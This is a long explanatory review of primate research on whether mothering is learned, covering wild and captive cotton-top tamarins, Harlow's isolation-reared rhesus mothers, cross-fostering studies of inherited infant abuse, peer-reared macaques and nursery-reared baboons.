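*Factors influencing the survival of wild cotton‐top tamarin (Saguinus oedipus) infants* (Savage, Snowdon and colleagues, 2021) draws on 20 years of field records, covering 126 litters born to 41 females. First-time mothers lost more of their infants than other mothers did, as in captivity. But a mother's earlier experience of caring for infants as a helper made no difference to infant survival. Anne Savage and Charles Snowdon had also reported the effect of early experience in the Wisconsin colony, so they are unlikely to have been biased against finding it in the wild.

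If first litters failed mainly because mothers lacked practice with siblings, the females who had practised should have lost fewer infants. A first litter can also fail because the mother is still growing, as in other primates, or has only just joined her group. Carrying a sibling does not teach a female how to nurse, so a mother learns some things from her first litter that she could not have learned by caring for siblings.

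Much of the danger to infants in the wild came from upheaval among the adults. More than a quarter of missing infants disappeared around the time a breeding adult died or was driven out, or the group then fell apart. When females joined a group already pregnant, observers rarely saw their infants after the first day. Groups with only one adult male also had fewer surviving infants, and even a careful mother can do little about any of these risks.

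However, about 85% of wild infants reached six months, and 90% of those still in the group at that age reached a year. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 77% survival to one year, compared with 62% in the Wisconsin colony. Field observers may miss some infants that die within hours of birth, which would inflate the wild figure, but the gap is still surprising given that the captive animals had plenty of food and no predators.

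In his 2011 lecture, Snowdon said that survival in the field rose with each extra helper and reached 100% in families of five or more, and that his captive families showed the same pattern. By 2021, with the full run of litters included, group size no longer predicted survival in the wild, but having at least two adult males did.

Proyecto Tití, Savage's own field project, still tells the public in *Our Discoveries* that infant care in tamarins is "learned, not instinctive", and lists caretaking experience among the things infant survival depends on. The colony studies give some support for this, but the 2021 field data do not.

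### Did captivity create the effect?

Captivity may explain why the two sets of results differ. An inexperienced female in an early colony was often young, separated from her family and caged with only one male, who might never have touched an infant either. In the wild, a new group commonly forms around two related males, usually brothers, and one breeding female, sometimes with a younger female. Even if a wild mother had somehow never carried an infant, her partners probably would have. They could carry the twins and bring them back to her to nurse, so her inexperience might have no visible effect.

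This account fits the captive records, where helpers were important, and the wild records, where a second male was. It fits the 1984 finding on fathers less well, because an experienced mate should also help if the account is right.

But captivity can't be the whole explanation, because the experienced mothers in Tardif and colleagues' comparison were captive too. Either captivity makes a mother's inexperience dangerous by leaving her without competent company, in which case practice does teach a young tamarin something and a good group makes up for the lack of it, or the inexperienced mothers differed in some other way, such as their age or how early they had left home, and practice may teach her nothing. People who say the effect is "just captivity" usually don't specify which of these they mean.

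### Or have wild females all had enough?

The other way to reconcile the results is a threshold. A tamarin may need a little experience with infants but gain nothing from more. Vitamin C has a similar effect on scurvy. A few limes make a large difference to sailors who otherwise get none, but among people who all eat fruit, the amount each person eats doesn't predict who gets scurvy.

Wild cotton-top daughters seem to stay with their families long enough to gain the experience that the colony work indicates is necessary, which is one or two litters of younger siblings. Wild females bear twins about once a year, according to Proyecto Tití, and the young in the 20-year study stayed in their birth group for 2.3 years on average, so a typical daughter would be present for two litters. The project's public page gives an earlier age for leaving, 12 to 18 months, but that still allows time for one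 litter.

Wild females also have to wait to breed. *No sex-biased dispersal in a primate with an uncommon social system* reports that, in tamarins more generally, a breeding female holds her position for 28 to 72 months, while the young mature at 12 to 25 months. While they wait, grown females stay in the group as subordinates and help care for its infants. In Colombia, some young cotton-tops left home when only four months old, too early to have met a younger sibling there, but they joined other groups, where they could have carried infants.

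If nearly every wild mother had passed the threshold, the field team could only have compared females with some practice to females with more. They would have found no effect of practice, even if complete novices would have done badly.

An effect as large as the captive one would have been hard to miss unless the sample included almost no complete novices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team had one first litter from each of the 41 mothers. Four of the mothers were complete novices, and all four lost their litters, as in the 1984 colony data, while 6 of the other 37 mothers lost theirs. If experience were irrelevant, all four novices would be among the ten mothers who lost litters only about one time in 500. If there were only two novices, and 6 of the other 39 mothers lost their litters, both novices would lose theirs by chance about one time in 30.

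The study could easily have missed a milder effect. If two of the four novices lost their litters, against 6 of the other 37 mothers, a split at least that uneven would come up by chance about one time in six. Helpers could well have softened the effect. The comparison may also have included fewer than 41 mothers, because the team could only know the early history of females it had already been watching.

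The threshold explanation looks somewhat better than the captivity one, mainly because it accounts for both the captive and wild results. However, the size of the threshold comes from the same colony work that the explanation is meant to defend. Unless researchers specify beforehand how much practice is enough, a threshold could also explain away almost any null result, including Silk's in bonnet macaques. For cotton-tops, the proposed threshold of one or two litters is specific enough to test.

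If the threshold is real, the learning-to-mother hypothesis holds only in part. A female cotton-top tamarin who had never lived with an infant would probably be a poor mother. But practice could not explain why a helper keeps carrying infants through the third or fourth litter she helps raise. She would need another reason, such as being allowed to stay in the group.

### What would decide it

The most useful fact about each mother is how many litters she lived with before she bred, because the explanations predict different patterns depending on that number. The percentages here are invented, and they assume mothers of similar age with equally good mates and helpers.

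| Litters lived with before breeding | First infants surviving if there is a low threshold | If practice teaches nothing | If every litter teaches a little more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| One | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Two | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Three | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The threshold and no-learning columns are identical from two litters upwards, and most wild females seem to fall in that range. Another 20 years of field records would therefore help little if they only added more typical females. The informative cases are the rare mothers who left home very early and joined a group without infants, or whose parents lost every later litter. A field team could compare their first litters with those of experienced first-time mothers in groups that had at least two males and no recent upheaval. If the inexperienced mothers did just as well, that would be evidence against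 the threshold, though good helpers might still be making up for their inexperience.

In a colony, researchers could keep all daughters at home until the same age, but give some of the mothers contraception so that no younger siblings were born. Each daughter would then get an experienced mate and similar housing. This would separate the effect of practice with infants from that of early removal from the family, which the old colony records tend to mix up. Repeating the experiment with inexperienced mates would show whether a competent father makes up for an incompetent mother.

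Researchers at Oak Ridge planned something close to this in an NIH-funded project. They would have assigned 24 female cotton-top tamarins to four groups, according to whether they lived with infant siblings before or after sexual maturity and whether they had already lived with an earlier litter. By recording how each female behaved towards her siblings and later towards her own young, they could have linked particular caregiving behaviours to later mothering instead of relying on survival alone.

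Even so, every female in the plan would live with at least one litter, so the design could not test the step from no litters to one, where most of the improvement should occur if the threshold explanation is right. It could show whether living with a second litter adds anything to the first, or whether a female learns more once she is mature.

Researchers are unlikely to run the missing comparison on cotton-tops now, because the species is critically endangered and the experiment would deliberately produce mothers who are expected to kill or neglect their infants. Common marmosets would be easier to get, but inexperienced mothers of that species kept half their infants alive. Old colony and zoo records are a more realistic source, if they show when each female left her family, which litters she had lived with by then, and whom she was paired with.

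## Rhesus monkeys raised without mothers or companions

In the 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow was studying how infant rhesus monkeys become attached to their mothers. At first without intending to, his laboratory at the University of Wisconsin produced mothers who neglected and killed their infants. His staff took newborns from their mothers and kept many of them alone in wire cages, as was routine in the colony. The females grew up barely able to mate. Harlow called those who had infants "motherless mothers", and most of them treated their infants badly.

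Rhesus mothers raised without mothers or companions had missed nearly everything in a young monkey's life, not only contact with infants. Their failures may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that a monkey has to learn to mother. A tamarin who left home before the next litter had at least lived with a family.

### What the females lacked

*Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* defines total isolation as raising an infant so that it cannot see, hear, smell or touch any other monkey. In partial isolation, the infant lives alone in a cage but can see, hear and smell other monkeys. Some Wisconsin infants also had a surrogate, a dummy mother made of wire or covered in cloth. The University of Oregon's *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments* reports that when a toy bear beating a drum frightened these infants, those with a cloth surrogate rubbed against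 the surrogate and calmed down, while those with a wire one threw themselves on the floor, rocked and screamed.

Stephens (1986), in *Maternal Deprivation Experiments in Psychology*, writes that the motherless mothers grew up in wire cages, either alone, with cloth surrogates or with peers. The main rearing conditions compare like this:

| Upbringing | What the infant could touch | Other monkeys it could see and hear |
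| --- | --- | --- |
| Total isolation in a closed chamber | No other monkey | None |
| Partial isolation in a wire cage | No other monkey | Neighbours |
| Wire cage with a cloth surrogate | A dummy | Neighbours |
| Wire cage with peers | Infants of the same age | Peers and neighbours |
| Growing up in the wild (the comparison mothers) | Mother, companions and probably younger infants | A whole group |

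If Stephens is right about the cages, the motherless mothers mainly lacked touch, since they could watch other monkeys, though not necessarily mothers with infants. Readers could easily picture these females in closed chambers because *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) discusses them but is mostly about total isolation.

### Nine mothers

Seay, Alexander and Harlow (1964), in *Maternal behavior of socially deprived rhesus monkeys*, compared four females who had grown up without mothers or playmates with four who had grown up in the wild. All four deprived females failed as mothers to their first infants. According to Stephens, two of the infants died, one after going blind and becoming partly paralysed, the other because its mother would not nurse it. He thinks the remaining two would probably also have died if the experimenters had not intervened.

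This comparison shows that something in a wild monkey's upbringing affects her mothering, but it doesn't identify what. Seay and colleagues' observations of five more females raised without their mothers are more informative because the females had grown up with different amounts of company. Of the nine deprived mothers in total, the two with some early social experience were adequate mothers and the seven with none were inadequate.

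If early company had no effect, every pair among the nine animals would be equally likely to be the two adequate mothers. There are 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 possible pairs, so the two animals with social experience would be that pair one time in 36, or just under 3% of the time.

That is decent evidence from so few animals, but judging one borderline mother differently could weaken it considerably. If the observers had also judged one of the seven unsocialised mothers adequate, both socialised mothers would be among the three adequate ones by chance one time in 12. If they had instead judged one of the two socialised mothers inadequate, the only adequate mother would be a socialised one by chance two times in nine.

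The observers also knew how each mother had grown up. This could hardly bias the record of an infant's death, but it could affect how they judged a mother who nursed her infant and also often pushed it away. The figure of 1 in 36 assumes that the researchers would have divided the mothers by social experience whatever the results. They could also have compared the nine life histories by age, type of cage or type of surrogate, and one of these might well have matched the differences in mothering by chance.

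### From nine females to fifty

Arling and Harlow (1967), in *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, repeated the comparison with wild-raised mothers, but watched for longer and balanced the groups for the sex of the infants. The deprived mothers again did much worse. Their infants played less with other young monkeys, showed less sexual behaviour and were far more aggressive. The infants' behaviour is a useful check on the earlier judgements because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the mother, although the data came from the same laboratory.

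Ruppenthal and colleagues (1976) then reviewed ten years of these births in *A 10-year perspective of motherless-mother monkey behavior* and classed the mothers as adequate, neglectful or abusive. Of 50 females who had grown up without mothers, 34 (68%) neglected or abused their first infant and 16 (32%) cared for theirs adequately.

For comparison, the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Determinants of Infant Abuse and Neglect In Group-Living Macaques* reports that mothers in two populations abused 5–10% of the infants born each year and abandoned 1–3%. Even the upper ends of these ranges add up to only 13%, or six or seven mothers out of 50. The comparison is a little unfair to the Wisconsin females, because the percentages cover all births and first-time mothers are the most likely to abandon an infant, but this can hardly explain the gap between 13% and 68%.

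Most of the mothers ignored their infants, but some crushed them against the cage floor or bit off their fingers. Stephens quotes Ruppenthal and colleagues' description of a female calmly chewing her infant's digits and trying to pull the rest of the umbilical cord out of its belly, which sounds more like gross incompetence than rage. But he also quotes an earlier Wisconsin report of mothers who went looking for their infants to hit or bite them. Practice at handling infants might well have helped the first female, but it is less obvious that it would have helped the mothers who sought out their infants to hurt them.

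Ruppenthal and colleagues found that contact with peers before adulthood greatly reduced a female's risk of inadequate mothering, as did contact with her own infant straight after birth. The sex of the infant also made a difference, so Arling and Harlow were right to balance it.

The finding on peers is a problem for the learning-to-mother hypothesis. A young monkey who plays with others her own age gets used to touching and being touched, and perhaps learns to control her aggression, but she never has to carry or protect a newborn. If playing with peers is enough to make most females adequate mothers, they don't need to practice mothering. The benefit may not be reliable, though, since Stephens cites a later Wisconsin report that peer-reared females abused their firstborns as much as isolated ones did.

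Another result conflicts more directly with the Wisconsin work. Meier (1965), at the US Public Health Service, also studied rhesus females raised in partial isolation. According to Stephens, all of them mothered normally after a natural birth, and only those who had a surgical delivery were inadequate. Perhaps Meier's animals had a less damaging upbringing, or his standard of adequate mothering was lower. Either way, partial isolation does not by itself guarantee bad mothering. The surgical cases also fit Ruppenthal and colleagues' finding on early contact, because a female recovering from surgery misses labour and may miss her infant's first hours.

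### Second infants

Three of the inadequate mothers in the 1964 study later cared normally for a second infant. Evidently, they could still acquire in adulthood whatever they had lacked.

Harlow and Suomi report that a rejected infant, unless its mother killed it, kept trying to reach her for weeks and months. It clung to her back and worked its way round towards her breast while she tried to get rid of it. She slowly became less brutal and less indifferent. From the fourth month on, mothers whose infants had managed to get close punished them less than normal mothers punished theirs, and allowed them more time on the nipple.

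Mothers who came to accept a first infant in this way were adequate or good with later ones. Most of those who ignored or abused the first infant throughout a six-month observation period remained inadequate, brutal or lethal with later infants. Ruppenthal and colleagues reported that females who had minimal contact with earlier infants rarely improved, even after as many as five births.

Those repeated failures suggest that pregnancy, birth and getting older were not enough. Harlow and Suomi concluded that the infants had served as "psychotherapists" to their mothers. On this view, close contact with the first infant was the treatment, and its effect carried over to the next infant, so the mother had done more than become attached to one animal.

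The link between a mother's contact with her first infant and better care of her second is probably the best evidence in the Wisconsin work that practice matters, though it concerns only adult females' practice with their own infants. But the mothers partly determined how much contact they had. A mildly disturbed female would be more likely to give in to a persistent infant, and she might also have done better with her second infant regardless of her experience with the first. The worst mothers had their contact cut short because they killed their infants or staff removed them. Contact would then predict improvement even if it taught the mother nothing. Similarly, carrying infants might predict later success as a mother among well-connected vervets without contributing to it.

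*Risk Factors for Infant Abuse and Neglect in Group-Living Rhesus Monkeys* covers 29 years of records. Neglect occurred mostly among first-time mothers, who did not repeat it, while abusers tended to abuse one infant after another. A female who abandons her firstborn gets almost no practice with it, but she usually keeps her next infant. This suggests that some mothers improve with their second infant without much contact with the first. However, these females lived among other monkeys' infants between births, unlike the caged Wisconsin mothers.

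The abusers are more like the Wisconsin mothers who never improved. They must have had a lot of contact with their infants, but it did not stop the abuse.

In a fair test, the experimenters would have set the amount of contact. They could have randomly assigned some inadequate mothers a sturdy foster infant and others none, then compared how the two groups treated their next newborn. The chimpanzee Barbara received something like this treatment during her months with the one-year-old Conan. She probably could not have got it from a newborn of her own, because an infant can force contact on a reluctant mother only if it can cling without help, as a rhesus newborn can.

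It is also unclear what the recovered mothers had learned. Harlow and Suomi mostly describe growing tolerance, with the mother no longer fighting the infant off and letting it suckle. These mothers became more permissive than normal ones, which is a little odd. A normal rhesus mother pushes her infant off the nipple more as it grows, so the recovered females may just have given up resisting.

### Unlearned mothering, or general damage?

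Monkeys raised in isolation did badly at nearly everything social, so their poor mothering may have had little to do with mothering itself. They could be terrified by a tennis ball, and some bit their own limbs so severely that staff had to kill them. They failed to groom and play, and some attacked huge adult males or beat juveniles. A newborn is a strange, moving object that clings to its mother and won't let go. A mother who cannot bear touch will probably treat her newborn badly even if she has all the skills of a good mother.

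Stephens notes that partial isolates did nearly as well as other monkeys on learning tasks, and that tests on total isolates showed little intellectual impairment. Mothers raised in isolation were therefore probably capable of learning to care for an infant. Their problem was more likely fear, aggression or lack of opportunity.

Another experiment that Harlow and Suomi report shows that an isolate's apparent lack of skill can be misleading. They introduced four males who had spent their first six months in total isolation to four normally sociable three-month-old females. At first the monkeys met for two hours a day, three days a week. Normal monkeys of the isolates' own age had attacked them in earlier tests, but these younger ones approached and clung to them. Within weeks the isolates were clinging back and playing, and by the age of one they explored, moved around and played roughly as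 much as their companions.

The males came to play in the rough, wrestling style of young males, which their female companions had never shown them. They may have worked some of it out with each other. But the result suggests that fear had been suppressing behaviour that needed little teaching, and the same could be true of maternal care in motherless mothers. The experiment did not test this, since all four isolates were male.

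But general damage doesn't explain everything, because mothering can fail or recover at least partly on its own. In the mothers who recovered, only maternal behaviour improved, while their sexual behaviour stayed as ineffective as before. If the same fear of other monkeys had caused both problems, one would expect both to ease. The Guggenheim Foundation's account describes group-living macaques that abuse their infants but behave normally with the rest of the group. In rodents, *Adolescent social isolation creates a latent vulnerability in maternal care* reports that females isolated in late adolescence nursed and licked their pups less but groomed themselves as much as others did.

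*Adequate mothering by partially isolated rhesus monkeys after observation of maternal care* provides the most direct evidence against a purely general explanation. The study included 13 laboratory-born females who stayed with their mothers for about four months. Some then lived alone in cages where they could see other monkeys but never a mother with an infant, and these females neglected their firstborns. Others also lived alone but could see mothers with infants in other cages. They accepted their own infants, although they held them in odd positions at first. Only females who had spent two or three years in a natural group both accepted their infants and held them normally.

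Both sets of caged females had gone without touch, so lack of touch alone can't explain why only one set neglected its infants. Watching mothers might have taught the other set what to do with an infant, or only made newborns familiar. Normal holding usually required experience of touch as well, which fits the idea that hands-on practice teaches skill. But females in the natural group had many kinds of physical contact besides carrying infants, and 13 animals is a small sample for comparing three upbringings. The caged females were also awkward only at first, so their lack of practice may have meant little more for their infants than some clumsy handling early on.

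### The price of the experiments

Few of the motherless mothers would mate, so the staff artificially inseminated them or restrained them for males in a device Harlow named the "rape rack". Harlow wrote that observers could hardly bear to watch infants crawl back to mothers who beat them. In a critique commissioned by three anti-vivisection societies, Stephens argues that many of the maternal-deprivation experiments merely illustrated what studies of deprived children had already established. That seems fair for the main finding, that extreme deprivation is ruinous, but less so for the recovery of some mothers, which surprised Harlow himself. According to the 2017 review that defines the two kinds of isolation, ethical rules would most likely forbid such procedures now. Scientific American's *Cruel Experiments on Infant Monkeys Still Happen All the Time* objected that researchers were still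 separating infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and deliberately stressing them.

Much of this suffering was also irrelevant to the learning-to-mother hypothesis. Testing it requires comparing females who handled infants when young with otherwise similar females who didn't, which would not have required isolating any monkeys.

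## Later rearing studies: being mothered, living with peers and living among infants

The Wisconsin motherless mothers had lacked so many things at once that researchers could not trace their behavior as mothers to any one of them. Later studies separated some of these factors. Some females had violent mothers, some grew up with peers but no mother, and others had a mother for a year and then lived where there were no younger infants. Hardly any of these studies recorded how much young females carried infants, so they test the learning-to-mother hypothesis only indirectly. They are more useful for showing what else in a female's upbringing affects how she treats her own infant.

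### Daughters of abusive mothers

Infant abuse runs in families among group-living rhesus monkeys. *Mechanisms underlying the intergenerational transmission of infant abuse in nonhuman primates* (Maestripieri, 2011) draws on records of more than 3,000 animals over five to seven generations, in which abuse was concentrated in particular maternal lines and the way mothers hurt their infants tended to differ between lines. *Long-Term Alterations of Glucocorticoid Receptor Expression and CD4+ T Cells* defines abuse as violent acts that distress the infant, such as dragging, crushing, throwing or sitting on it. Abusive mothers also tend to reject their infants early, pushing them away or twisting round so that the infants cannot reach the mother's chest.

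A daughter who grows up with an abusive mother also has that mother's genes, so a family pattern of abuse can't show whether genes or upbringing matters. Cross-fostering separates the two by moving newborns between mothers. The cause is probably upbringing if the daughters later behave like their foster mothers, and inheritance or something that happened in the womb if they behave like their birth mothers.

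Maestripieri cross-fostered rhesus females in large outdoor groups at the Yerkes field station in Georgia, within a day or two of their birth. He then waited four or five years for them to give birth and watched each with her first infant for three to four months. Science News' *Mother Knows Worst* gives the results, which he published in 2005:

| Born to | Reared by | Abused their own first infant |
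| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive mother | Abusive mother | 5 of 8 |
| Non-abusive mother | Abusive mother | 4 of 8 |
| Abusive mother | Non-abusive mother | 0 of 6 |
| Non-abusive mother | Non-abusive mother | 0 of 9 |

All nine abusers had grown up with an abusive mother. If upbringing made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 34 chance that all four abusers born to non-abusive mothers had abusive foster mothers, and about a 1 in 36 chance that all five born to abusive mothers had stayed with those mothers. The chance of both is about 1 in 1,200. Maestripieri's 2011 slides give slightly different group sizes, but a small correction would not undo the result.

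The evidence against inheritance is much weaker. Among the females with abusive upbringings, five of eight became abusers if their birth mother was abusive and four of eight if she was not. But even if inheritance raised an abused female's risk of becoming an abuser from 40% to 75%, groups of eight would still show at most one extra abuser among the daughters of abusive mothers about one time in four. The results for the gently reared females don't rule out inheritance either, since a genetic vulnerability might show itself only in animals that had suffered abuse. The data support Maestripieri's statement in HealthDay's *Child Abuse a Pattern of Experience* (2005) that "We can't just blame bad genes", but not a much stronger claim.

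Seven of the 16 females reared by abusers did not abuse their own infants, so something besides upbringing must matter, and it could well be partly genetic. Maestripieri reports that abusive mothers are more likely to carry the short form of the serotonin transporter gene, which codes for a protein that clears the signalling chemical serotonin from between nerve cells. *Variation in the serotonin transporter genotype is associated with maternal restraint* links the same gene to how much rhesus mothers restrain and reject their infants. Cross-fostering results also do not always favour upbringing as the explanation for behaviour. *Similarities in affiliation and aggression between cross-fostered rhesus macaque females* (2003) reports that fostered females resembled their biological mothers in friendliness and aggression.

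Being reared by an abusive foster mother also exposes a daughter to influences other than the abuse. The daughter joins the foster mother's family, usually acquires a rank close to hers, and may watch how she treats later infants. Maestripieri notes that abuse is associated with social stress. If abusive mothers tend to live under more stress than others, their foster daughters may be under the same stress when they give birth.

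### What an abused daughter takes with her

An abused daughter might copy her mother's behavior, or the abuse might alter her temperament. Families differ in how mothers hurt their infants, which fits with copying, although relatives also share genes. Maestripieri and his colleagues measured a breakdown product of serotonin in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord of young rhesus monkeys, 43 with their own mothers and 16 with foster mothers. Those whose mothers often rejected them had less of it, whether the mother was their own or not. Among abused females, those that became abusers had less than those that did not.

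Maestripieri proposes that abuse and rejection leave a female anxious and impulsive, so she reacts badly to her own infant. If so, her problem has little to do with not knowing how to hold or feed it. Living among infants evidently does not guarantee good mothering, since these females grew up in a large group with infants in it and more than half of the abused ones still abused their own. Nobody reported how often the females carried infants when young, but the abused ones presumably had some chance to.

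Harsh care may increase a young female's interest in infants. Maestripieri (2005), in *Effects of early experience on female behavioural and reproductive development*, reports that macaque females with harsh and inconsistent mothers tended to have higher responses of the stress hormone cortisol, and that females with higher cortisol responses were more interested in infants. If abused juveniles are both more interested in infants and more likely to hurt their own later, a handling study in a colony with several abusive families could find that frequent handlers became worse mothers, even if handling taught them something useful. Silk's bonnet macaques showed a slight trend in that direction, though there is no evidence that abuse caused it.

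The link between being abused and becoming abusive looks weaker in figures for abuse victims than in figures for abusers. Of the abused monkeys, 56% became abusers, but all the abusers had had abusive mothers. Maestripieri gives similar figures for people, with 20–30% of maltreated children becoming abusive parents but 70% of abusive parents reporting that they were maltreated. Only the first figure in each pair estimates how likely a victim is to become an abuser. Researchers also disagree about how far findings in monkeys apply to people. William Mason, a primatologist quoted in Science News, thinks it "seldom possible" to treat monkeys' social behaviour as analogous to ours.

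### Ordinary differences between mothers

Most mothers are not abusive, but they differ in how closely they guard an infant and how readily they respond to it. Daughters may resemble their mothers in these traits too. *Intergenerational transmission of maternal behavioral traits in mice*, which reviews earlier primate work, reports that how much contact captive vervet females had with their mothers in their first six months predicted how much they later had with their own infants. But the vervets grew up with their own mothers, so genes could explain this.

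*Genetic and environmental factors in the intergenerational transmission of maternal care* (2018) used cross-fostering to study such differences in rhesus monkeys. It followed 27 infant females, 21 of whom grew up with their biological mothers and six with foster mothers. Observers recorded how the mothers treated them from birth to 12 weeks and, four to five years later, how these females treated their own newborns.

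Protective mothers had protective daughters whether or not the daughters had been fostered, so some of this resemblance probably comes from upbringing. For aggressiveness and sensitivity to the infant, the relationship between the mother's behavior and her daughter's depended on whether the daughter had been fostered, which suggests that inheritance plays a larger part in some aspects of mothering than in others.

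Six fostered females are very few for that conclusion. With six animals, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a moderate effect of upbringing on sensitivity could be real and go undetected. The result for protectiveness is more trustworthy than the contrast with the other traits, because small samples hide a resemblance much more often than they produce a very strong one by chance. The paper calls its findings preliminary.

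The cross-fostering experiments vary the kind of mother a female has. They say nothing about females with no mother at all.

### Companions but no mother

Peer-reared monkeys grow up with others of their own age and without adults, but the details vary a lot between laboratories. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* describes infants that live with one partner throughout, infants whose partners change, and infants that meet others for a limited time and otherwise live alone. Infants are also separated from their mothers at different ages, from the day of birth to a year or more.

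In *Intergenerational effects of mother's early rearing experience on offspring treatment*, Sproul Bassett, Wood and colleagues (2020) watched 176 rhesus mothers with their infants for five minutes at a time, twice a week. Of these mothers, 95 had grown up with their own mothers, 49 had grown up without adults but always with three peers, and 32 had grown up with a fleece-covered dummy and limited daily time with peers.

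Rhesus mothers normally begin pushing their infants off the nipple in the third month, as weaning starts. In 68 of the pairs, the mother started earlier. Peer-reared mothers did this most, except in the first month, when dummy-reared mothers did. After that, the dummy-reared mothers cradled their infants a great deal and seldom rejected them.

From the second month, the females with constant companions did worse than those with a dummy and a little play, which is odd if company prepares a female for motherhood. This doesn't quite contradict the Wisconsin finding that contact with peers protected against bad mothering, since many of the Wisconsin females without peers had no companions at all. A little play may be enough, and living constantly with other infants may do some harm of its own. According to Bastian (2003), rhesus monkeys that spent their first six months with peers and no adults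 were inappropriately aggressive, and colony staff more often had to remove them from their groups for it. An aggressive female might well push her infant away too early.

The change in the dummy-reared mothers after the first month looks like learning from their own infants. Something similar happened more slowly to the Wisconsin mothers whose infants wore down their resistance. But individual mothers may not have changed. The infants that fared worst in the first month may have died or gone to a nursery, in which case the later averages would come from the calmer mothers.

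Bassett's 2010 thesis, *Factors Contributing to Premature Maternal Rejection*, found that first-time mothers were no more likely than other mothers to reject their infants early. Bassett concluded that early rejection was not simply due to a lack of experience with an infant. That conclusion seems right but limited. A first-time mother from a normal group may have handled many other females' infants, so she isn't necessarily a beginner. Rejection is also a much better measure of willingness than of skill, since a mother who held her infant upside down would not count as rejecting it.

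Infants whose mothers rejected them early were more aggressive, spent more time passively watching, and had more cortisol in their blood, regardless of how the mothers had been reared. It is unknown whether the rejected daughters later rejected their own infants.

### A year with the mother, then only peers

Neither the peer-reared nor the dummy-reared mothers had grown up with a mother, so their poor mothering could have come from that, from never having lived with younger infants, or from both. Housing practices at the Biomedical Primate Research Centre in Rijswijk, the Netherlands, happened to separate these two possible causes. For years the centre took young rhesus monkeys from their mothers at twelve months and housed them with others of the same age. Colonies did this partly because they expected mothers to conceive sooner once they stopped nursing. From 1996 the centre gradually moved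 its females into new groups where daughters stayed with their mothers, as they do in the wild.

Rox, Waasdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Multigenerational Social Housing and Group-Rearing Enhance Female Reproductive Success*, used the centre's records from 1996 to 2019 to compare three kinds of mother in the new groups:

| How the female grew up | How her mother grew up | Females | Mean age at first breeding season with a male |
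| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With peers, or by hand | Not part of the comparison | 35 | 13.8 years |
| In a mixed-age group | With peers, or by hand | 120 | 5.4 years |
| In a mixed-age group | In a mixed-age group | 74 | 4.1 years |

Infants of the peer- or hand-reared females were less likely to survive to age one or to age three than infants of the group-reared females whose mothers had also grown up in groups. The females' upbringing had no detectable effect on how often they gave birth, so the problem seems to have been keeping infants alive.

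"Peer-reared" means something much milder here than in the American study. Of the 35 females, 31 had spent their whole first year with their mothers and only four were hand-reared, so lack of mothering is a poor explanation for their losses. But they had lacked contact with infants. Rhesus monkeys breed seasonally, so a female who left her mother's group at twelve months would have left at about the time the next infants were born. She then lived with animals of her own age, and probably saw no newborns until one of them gave birth.

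This fits the learning-to-mother hypothesis better than anything in the cross-fostering experiments. Rox and colleagues also cite earlier work in which peer-reared mothers more often carried their infants upside down or facing outwards, which can keep an infant from reaching the breast. The caged rhesus females who had only watched other mothers through a barrier made the same sort of mistake at first. Females with no hands-on experience may therefore lack the skill of holding an infant correctly, even if they are willing to mother.

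Data from the next generation support the same conclusion. The 120 daughters of peer- or hand-reared mothers grew up in groups that contained infants. Rox and colleagues found no difference in infant survival between these daughters and females whose mothers had been group-reared. If the older females had lost infants because of their genes, their daughters should have inherited part of the weakness. Rox and colleagues suggest that the daughters made up for their mothers' shortcomings because they lived among infants, and perhaps because receiving worse care made them more interested in infants.

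This result calls for caution, because the daughters' infants also did not survive significantly better than those of the peer- and hand-reared females, although the difference came close (p = 0.06 for survival to one year). The daughters were thus statistically indistinguishable from both other groups. They may also have had little disadvantage to overcome, since a mother who spent a year with her own mother and lost somewhat more infants than average isn't necessarily a bad mother to the ones that survive.

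The age gap is a more serious problem. The peer- and hand-reared females were on average 13.8 years old when their recorded breeding began, compared with 5.4 and 4.1 for the others. Rox and colleagues found no effect of age on reproductive success, but the groups overlapped so little in age that this is weak evidence against one, as with the mangabey mothers in Uganda.

Females nearly fourteen years old had probably also borne infants in the old peer groups. One might expect that experience to make up for a lack of practice in youth, as it apparently did for some of the Wisconsin mothers. If these females' infants still died more often, either early practice has an effect that later practice can't replace, or something else caused the extra deaths.

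One possible explanation is that the older and younger females lived in different kinds of groups. Staff had put the older females, the founders, together with unrelated females, while the younger ones grew up with mothers and often sisters who could support them in a fight. Rox and colleagues' wider comparison suggests that the type of group matters: 243 of 304 infants (80%) survived their first year in groups of peers with no families, compared with 806 of 894 (90%) in groups with families. A founder in a new group got only some of the benefits of living with relatives, so she could have lost more infants to kidnapping or harassment even if she was a capable mother. Ruling this out would require comparing the first infants of peer-reared and group-reared females of the same age who entered the same new groups.

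### Baboons from a nursery

Nursery-reared olive baboons in a Texas colony had nearly the opposite experience, with no mothering but a later life among infants. Neal, Schapiro and colleagues (2024) report in *Nursery- vs. Mother-Reared Baboons* that staff took the infants from their mothers within a day of birth and kept them in an incubator with a hanging cloth surrogate. The infants began meeting peers for half an hour a day in the third week, spent all day with them by the eighth, and lived with them full time from the twelfth. At two years old they joined breeding groups of 12 to 16 females with infants and juveniles.

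Neal and colleagues compared births to 100 females, 53 of them mother-reared. The nursery-reared females did about as well as the others. On average, 95% of their recorded pregnancies ended in a live birth, against 96% for mother-reared females. Live births reflect health more than mothering, but the figures for neglect and infant deaths showed no sign of a problem either. Mother-reared females were the mothers of 60% of the infants that staff moved to the nursery because of neglect, and of 68% of the infants that died in the group before they were a year old.

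Neal and colleagues' numbers are small. Their percentages imply only ten cases of neglect, three of them by a single nursery-reared female, and three of the 22 infants that died belonged to one mother-reared female. Each group's share of the neglect and deaths would also need a different interpretation if one group had borne most of the infants. So the study could have missed a moderate disadvantage from nursery-rearing, but not one as large as that seen in the Wisconsin mothers.

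Neal and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this result. In it, baboons that spent their first two years in a nursery were as likely as mother-reared ones to bear live young and keep them alive for 180 days. They suspect that baboons are less affected by nursery rearing than macaques are. But unlike the Rijswijk females, the nursery-reared baboons moved into a group with infants while still juveniles, before most of them would have bred, so they had time to watch and perhaps handle newborns.

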